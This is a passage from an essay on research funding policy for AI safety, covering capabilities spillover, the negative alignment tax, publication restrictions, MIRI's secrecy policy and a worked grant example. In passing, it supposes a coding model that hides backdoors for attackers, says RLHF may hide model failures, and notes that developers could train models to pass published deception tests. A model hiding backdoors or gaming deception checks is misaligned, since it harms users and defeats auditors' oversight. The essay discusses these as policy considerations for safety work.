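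How much safety research a funder gives up through caution depends heavily on which effects the funder wants to avoid. A funder who avoids only gains in general abilities can still support many topics, but one who also avoids making AI more profitable will have to refuse most research that fixes a fault customers notice. That funder may have good reasons to fear a commercial race, but should expect to give up far more safety research.

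The two came closer on whether safety researchers should build larger models just to study their dangers sooner. The human-feedback researcher had some sympathy for the view that they shouldn't. They could work on current models, prepare, and wait for others to build the larger ones. Most of the early discoveries could still be made later. But if safety researchers permanently refused to do any work with spillover, they would never make those discoveries.

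A third participant thought safety researchers were unusually good at coming up with new ideas, and gave human feedback as an example. The human-feedback researcher replied that clever ideas had mattered less than spending money on larger models, and that to the extent people worried about safety had sped up AI, they had done so mainly by training GPT-3 at OpenAI, which they expected to be a big advance in capabilities. If so, some of the harm attributed to alignment research came from capabilities research by people who also cared about safety.

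Time is still valuable. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that even if AI does most of the alignment research, developers need enough time at each stage to ensure that the AI they build next won't destroy humanity. But refusing grants is a poor way to gain that time if spillover from the whole field speeds up capabilities by only a few weeks.

### A negative alignment tax

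*The case for a negative alignment tax* goes further and treats some spillover as an advantage. The alignment tax is negative when making an AI system safe also makes it perform better. The essay assumes that companies will build ever more capable AI whatever safety researchers do. On that assumption, companies will adopt a safety method that improves performance just to keep up with their competitors, but will adopt one that reduces performance only out of goodwill or because regulation requires it. The ideal method would remove the risk of catastrophe and be so useful that any company without it would fall behind.

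The essay's main example is RLHF, which every leading developer adopted, including some with little apparent interest in alignment. The essay also quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper, which found that training for helpfulness and harmlessness made large models more capable but made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters less capable. Another example is OpenAI's o1, which resisted jailbreaks much better than earlier models and was also better at solving problems. The essay attributes both gains to rewarding each step of the model's reasoning, but a commenter noted that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied using that method.

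Several commenters objected that a useful model isn't necessarily a safe one. The essay compares GPT-4 with the pretrained model that OpenAI fine-tuned to make it, and finds GPT-4 both more useful and more aligned. But an AI that ignores every instruction is neither useful nor aligned, so the comparison partly measures the same thing twice. The fine-tuning also taught GPT-4 to answer questions, which makes it more useful and possibly more dangerous. It taught GPT-4 to refuse some questions too, which makes it safer but slightly less useful. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model more useful overall even if the safety part makes it less so. One commenter expected a model trained only to be helpful to be even more capable.

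The same problem is easier to see in a model that writes code. Suppose that before safety training, the model writes professional code but sometimes hides a backdoor for attackers in it. After training, it writes beginner-level code without backdoors. The training has made the model safer but clearly worse at coding. If training instead improves the code but leaves the backdoors, customers will be pleased with the model until an attacker exploits one.

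Another commenter pointed out that alignment work can improve AI on average while safe AI remains harder to build than dangerous AI. Companies would profit from the improvement, but whether they build something safe would depend on that difference in difficulty. Another argued that RLHF hides failures by training models to avoid actions that people recognise as bad. AE Studio's researchers accepted that RLHF is imperfect and probably won't work for much more powerful systems, but replied that models without it would explain to anyone how to make anthrax. They said they wanted methods that companies couldn't use for capabilities without also getting the safety benefit.

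The argument shows that a funder shouldn't reject a method only because it improves performance. Power-averse agents, for example, may be safe to study, but companies have little reason to use them. The argument doesn't show that a funder should look for methods with large capability gains. Companies have reason to pay for a profitable method once someone has shown that it works, so a grant matters most before then, or for checking whether the safety benefit is real.

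### Refusing good work and funding harmful work

A cautious funder will sometimes refuse good work, and a permissive one will sometimes fund harmful work. These errors differ in how easily people can notice and correct them.

| | Refusing good work | Funding harmful work |
|---|---|---|
| What people lose | A safety method, and perhaps a researcher | Time before dangerous AI arrives |
| What they can see afterwards | Very little, unless someone else does the work | The publication and some of its uses, but not the lost time |
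| Whether they can undo it | Often, by funding the work later | Hardly ever, once others have the result |

The harm done by refusing to fund a project is harder to see than the harm done by spillover. H3's designers explained how induction heads had influenced them, so outsiders could trace that spillover years later, but nobody can trace the effects of a paper that was never written. A funder who looks only at visible mistakes will therefore find more cases of harmful spillover than of excessive caution, even if excessive caution is more common. Other harms from funding are also hard to see, such as the false sense of security that Guest and colleagues warn about. The advocate of minimal spillover in the Altman debate thought that funders could use the spillover argument to refuse many useful projects, and said that safety engineers in other industries don't accept it.

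Publication is permanent, though slower capabilities progress later may offset part of the speed-up. A refusal is easier to reverse, because the funder can approve the same project a year later. But by then the applicant may have taken another job, and the field has lost a year of work. A long series of refusals is harder to reverse than a single one, because a funder can't quickly create a generation of experienced engineers.

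One commenter on the 2023 essay argued that this comparison favours caution. If the cautious theorists are wrong and people follow their advice, experimental alignment research slows down, but capabilities research slows down even more. If they are right and people ignore them, AI arrives sooner in exchange for alignment work that is less useful. The first half of this argument is doubtful for grants, because if all alignment research speeds up AI by less than 1 per cent, refusing to fund some of it will slow alignment far more than capabilities.

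Being able to reverse a refusal is valuable only if the funder learns more before deciding again. Suppose a project has a 60 per cent chance of reducing the probability of catastrophe by 0.003 percentage points and a 40 per cent chance of increasing it by 0.002 points. Funding it now gives an expected reduction of 0.001 points. Suppose also that waiting a year lowers the possible reduction to 0.002 points and leaves the possible increase unchanged. If the funder will know by then which effect the project would have, waiting gives an expected reduction of 0.0012 points, slightly more than funding it now. If the funder learns nothing and funds it anyway, the expected reduction is only 0.0004 points.

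When a funder refuses a project, it gets no results to learn from. It can still check after a year or two whether rejected applicants found other money, what they published, and who used their work. This would miss the projects that nobody else funded, but it would show whether the funder's predictions of spillover had been accurate.

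## Funding the work under conditions instead of refusing it

A funder who worries about a project's capabilities externality can fund the project with conditions. The grant agreement can limit who sees the results, what the team builds, when it publishes and where it works.

| Condition | What it prevents | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the results | Other developers reuse them | Other safety researchers can't use or check them either |
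| Share them within a trusted group | Most developers reuse them | A member may leak them or take the knowledge to a company |
| Publish the finding but not the code | Developers reuse it at once | Companies with many engineers can write their own code |
| Pay only for the safety part | The grant pays for capabilities directly | Someone else may add the missing part |
| Delay until others have found the idea | The grant speeds up AI much | The safety benefit comes late too |
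| Fund it only in an organisation that won't build larger models | The grantee's employer uses the results first | Publication still gives them to everyone |

### Choosing how widely to publish

The essay *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023) describes four audiences of increasing size. A private document reaches a few trusted people. A post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum is public, but an unusually large share of its readers care about alignment. A preprint reaches academics, and a conference paper has the widest and most mixed readership. The order isn't strict, since Neel Nanda's work on modular arithmetic spread among academics after his Twitter posts about it went viral.

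The essay recommends that researchers show work with high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people first, and publish work with low potential widely. It ranks new insights into how networks function as the riskiest, because they could change how developers design or train models. Probes and other detection methods carry less risk, and another example of a known mechanism carries very little. The essay advises researchers who are unsure to ask someone more senior. It adds that beginners without a mentor needn't worry much, because a first project is very unlikely to do great harm.

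The essay advises caution by default because nobody can take back a publication. It also warns against relying on a record of harmless publications. A few findings account for most of the impact, so a researcher who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

These rules let a funder set conditions before there are any results to measure. But according to the same essay, interpretability tools are likely to help capabilities roughly in proportion to how much they help alignment. If so, the rules will restrict much of the most valuable safety research.

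Restricting the audience may harm research less than it seems to, because most of the direct benefit of sharing results comes from a small number of people working on similar problems. It does more harm to careers, since academics need publications and newcomers need something to show employers. A funder who asks for secrecy may therefore attract fewer people from both groups.

Withholding some results also helps auditors, apart from any concern about speeding up AI. Developers may train their models to pass any published test for deception, so keeping a few tests private gives auditors a better check.

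### Too much publication or too little

The essay includes opinions from several researchers. Nanda opposed secrecy and thought that what researchers work on matters more than who they share it with. He thought most research that would do direct harm if published probably isn't worth doing. Stephen Casper, another interpretability researcher, made a similar point and added that people who do risky work should have no stake in the profits.

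A contributor who signed as Lucius thought interpretability had been harmless only because it was still weak. He guessed that alignment would require researchers to understand language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training it. He expected such knowledge to improve capabilities enormously, and wanted researchers to agree on confidentiality rules before they needed them.

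In the comments, people disagreed about whether to publish interpretability research when far more people work on capabilities. One thought publishing was clearly good, because a useful paper would speed up interpretability by a larger proportion than capabilities. James Payor thought researchers published too much, because the capabilities field has more people and stronger incentives to exploit a finding. He admired Anthropic's research on transformers but thought publishing it had probably been harmful, though he conceded that it had had little effect yet, good or bad. Someone replied that interpretability researchers publish too few conference papers, though perhaps too many blog posts.

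The case for publishing is strong for ordinary papers, and Payor's worry applies mainly to rare ones. Suppose 200 people work on interpretability and 20,000 on capabilities. An ordinary paper saves every interpretability researcher a week, but only one in 1,000 capabilities researchers, so the average saving in capabilities is less than three minutes of working time per person. If a rare paper instead reveals a better network design that every developer adopts, both fields may gain equally per researcher, and capabilities will gain 100 times as many weeks of work in total.

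One commenter guessed, without giving a calculation, that publishing norms could change the speed of capabilities progress by about 10 per cent, and thereby change the chance of human extinction by 0.1 to 1 percentage point. The human-feedback researcher in the Altman debate expected a much smaller effect on speed, less than 1 per cent, from safety research done with no concern for spillover.

The two main opponents nearly agreed on a test in which good machine-learning engineers would list the ten things to read to get better at their work. One offered an even bet that none of Chris Olah's interpretability articles would make the list, while the other wanted odds of two to one. Nobody appears to have run the survey. It would be cheap, but it would show what engineers find instructive, which may not be what speeds up AI.

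### Soares's network

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares supported a network of researchers from different organisations who would share results freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. This arrangement falls between publishing everything and keeping each result inside one organisation.

Soares didn't think interpretability researchers urgently needed to keep their work private. He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would hinder its growth. But he expected researchers to stumble on serious capability improvements before they learned enough to make AI safe, so they would have to start working privately before that happened. He also thought it was much more important to keep direct capabilities research private.

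It is hard to know when to start keeping research private. One commenter suggested doing so "once it feels like you're really getting somewhere", with confidentiality agreements, a central list of trusted people and organisations, and perhaps a forum off the public internet. In the debate about the publishing essay, someone suggested a website where researchers choose who can read their work, but couldn't picture it working. Nobody appears to have announced such a network since, though people running a private one might not announce it.

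A larger network is more useful but more likely to leak results. If each member has a 2 per cent chance of leaking an important result in a year, and the leaks are independent, a network of 10 has an 18 per cent chance of at least one leak. A network of 30 has a 45 per cent chance.

Soares's promise also covers what members do with their knowledge, which is harder to check than whether they leak documents. A member who joins an AI company can keep every document private and still use what they learned to design a better model. Excluding people who already work at such companies would reduce this risk, but it would also exclude some of the best interpretability researchers.

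Commenters on the publishing essay disagreed about how independent a safety team can be of its employer. One thought Anthropic's interpretability team probably chose its own research. Another suspected that its members wanted to impress their colleagues, who would be most excited by results that improved capabilities. Neither offered inside evidence. A funder can avoid this pressure by supporting only organisations that don't build larger models, but those organisations may change their plans, as some companies with safety-minded founders have. This condition also does little unless the grantee limits what it publishes, since any company can read a public paper.

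Secrecy is especially harmful when the result is a tool, because it keeps users from improving it. The commenter 1a3orn pointed out that cars and software libraries became good through thousands of small changes by the people who used them. 1a3orn would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then easily look inside their models. Withholding only the code also prevents users from making these improvements. It does little to stop others from applying a theoretical finding, because the explanation is the useful part. H3's designers, for example, used Anthropic's explanation of induction heads, not its software.

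### MIRI's secrecy policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has run the longest documented trial of secrecy in alignment research. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that its research would become "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay internal unless someone decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction Axios had seen to concerns about publishing dangerous AI research.

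MIRI was trying to clarify basic concepts, such as what it means to aim an AI system at a goal, and thought nobody could predict where such research would lead. The results might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates upper and lower limits for an answer so that users know how large the error could be. That makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so results like it would be safe to publish. Or they might resemble probability theory, which was central to the discovery of machine learning even though it doesn't classify photographs by itself. Because MIRI couldn't tell which to expect, it favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

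MIRI had other reasons for the policy too. Its researchers had been avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to share, and they reported thinking more freely in closed meetings. MIRI also wanted to spend less time explaining half-finished ideas that few outsiders found useful. It expected the policy to make recruitment and fundraising harder and to reduce feedback, but to speed up its research significantly overall.

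That speed-up is hard to see in the results. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", partly because it was moving too slowly. The project sought a new foundation for AI that would be easier to align than neural networks. Soares didn't know whether the team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. Such an ambitious project could easily have failed even if the research had been open, so this is weak evidence against secrecy.

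MIRI kept most of its research private and still raised money from a large funder. Open Philanthropy gave it $4.38 million in 2020, most of the support MIRI reported for that year.

*A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* says that in some areas nobody outside MIRI really knows what it tried or why that didn't work, so others may repeat the same mistakes. Caution can also limit discussion without any formal policy. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* says researchers avoid discussing in detail how general AI might work because they don't want to help build it, which "massively hampers" the debate about alignment.

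The most detailed insider criticism concerns a later, smaller project. Thomas Kwa worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, on a team that Soares loosely mentored. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), Kwa judged that the team had been "overly cautious with infosec" (information security). The team feared that Soares's way of thinking would spread through the alignment community to OpenAI and help it improve capabilities. Kwa concluded that the team hadn't had enough evidence for this fear and should have shared more.

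The rules were hard to follow. Team members could share their own ideas outside the group but needed Soares's approval to share his. Because the aim of the project was to learn how Soares thought, they had to work out which parts of an idea came from him before sharing it. Kwa said this discouraged them from sharing at all. Soares also kept most of his detailed ideas from the team because they were close to capabilities research. He later said he had meant to leave decisions about sharing to the team leader's judgement, and that the others may not have understood this.

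The secrecy also delayed criticism. When the team finally spoke to an outside researcher, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left the project earlier if he had heard them sooner. Kwa also blamed the disappointing results on the team's inexperience and poor communication with Soares.

A member of the team later roughly estimated a 15 per cent chance that the way of thinking was useful for capabilities. If it was, there was a 15 per cent chance that it would spread even if the team was careful, and a 50 per cent chance if they talked to many people without publishing. By these estimates, talking freely would have raised the chance of spillover from about 2 per cent to 7.5 per cent. That could justify secrecy if the spillover would be very harmful, but caution burdened the team every day, even while it had nothing dangerous to hide.

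Kwa suggested working publicly until the results became impressive, then working privately. He thought a breakthrough was unlikely to arrive all at once, so there would be time to switch. This plan would have suited his team, which never produced an impressive result. It is riskier for the kind of insight MIRI worried about in 2018, whose uses may become clear only years after publication.

MIRI is no longer much of a test of secret research. MIRI (2025) described its main work as warning the public about superintelligence and helping governments stop its development, and said it continued only a small amount of alignment research in-house. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, in addition to the $3.4 million raised in its first fundraiser in six years. In autumn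 2026, MIRI's updates page covered policy and communication.

### Applying the conditions to a debugging tool

Suppose a team asks for $600,000 to build a debugging tool for language models. One part would help auditors trace a suspicious answer to the mechanism inside the model that produced it. The other would show developers which training examples caused an error and suggest replacements.

Each unit of gain or harm in the table is a change of 0.001 percentage points in the chance of catastrophe. All the numbers are invented, and they already allow for replaceability and clawback. The funder could gain 2 units by spending the money on something else, so the tool is worth funding only if its net gain is more than 2 units.

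| Condition | Safety gain | Harm | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: publish the whole tool | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| Withhold everything | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Share it with five auditing groups | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Publish a description but not the code | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Pay only for the auditing part and publish it | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Wait until others publish a similar tool | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Fund it in an organisation that won't build larger models, and publish it | 5 | 7 | −2 |

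Restricting the grant to the auditing part is the only condition that changes the decision from refusal to approval. If nothing is published, the project is harmless but not worth the money. Publishing only a description of the tool is worse than publishing the whole tool, because AI companies can afford to write their own version and most auditors can't.

The figures for sharing assume a 20 per cent chance of a leak. Without a leak, the five groups produce a gain of 3 and a harm of 0.3. If the tool leaks, the result is the same as publishing all of it. If the chance of a leak were below about 15 per cent, sharing would also beat the alternative use of the money.

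The decision depends on whether the two parts can be separated. If developers could easily build the missing part from the published one, the harm from the auditing part might be 3 instead of 1, and the net gain would fall to 1. The funder should then refuse, unless it can find auditing groups that are very unlikely to leak. It could pay for a small prototype and ask an independent engineer to try to build the missing part before it commits the rest of the money.

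### Whether conditions still work in 2026

Withholding code is less useful now that AI agents can finish some large software projects. If an agent can rebuild a tool from its description in two days, withholding the code delays its spread by two days. Small auditing groups can use agents too, so they would lose less than the table suggests, but the condition would still offer very little protection.

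Automated research could also make publication riskier. A company's researchers don't have time to try every idea in every interpretability paper, but thousands of AI agents might be able to. A finding that people would have overlooked for years could then reach a company's next model within months. But the same agents might soon discover the idea without the paper, in which case withholding it would gain little time.

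Keeping results private has also become harder. METR (2026) reported that attackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to frontier models, targeted it in early May. They relied heavily on agents to search its public systems for weaknesses, and tried to trick staff into giving them access. During the same period, METR accidentally exposed a tool for querying its database. A three-person grantee would probably be easier to attack than METR, so a funder who requires secrecy should also pay for security.

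Grantees may disclose results even if nobody attacks their systems. A researcher who asks a commercial AI model to analyse an unpublished finding sends the finding to the company that runs the model. The funder could require a contract that prohibits the company from using the data, or pay for grantees to run an open model on their own computers. The open model may be less capable, which would slow the research.

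A grantee who agrees not to publish an idea until others have found it could wait for years after they do, because a company might use the idea in secret. A fixed publication date would limit the wait. Secrecy at the leading companies also means that public research may mostly help their competitors catch up. This matters more to a funder who worries about how many companies will be able to build dangerous AI than to one who worries about when the first will arrive.

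A delay does more harm when less time is left. If critical AI is two years away, a one-year embargo halves the time auditors have to use a new tool. MIRI recognised in 2018 that spillover from theory was less of a concern if general AI was near, because developers would have little time to turn the theory into better systems. A long embargo on theory is therefore harder to justify now than it was then, at least for a funder who expects critical AI soon.

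Paying only for the safety part is more robust than the other conditions because it doesn't require anyone to keep a secret. But an AI agent may be able to build the part the funder didn't pay for. The funder can check this before publication by asking a current agent to finish the tool from the prototype.
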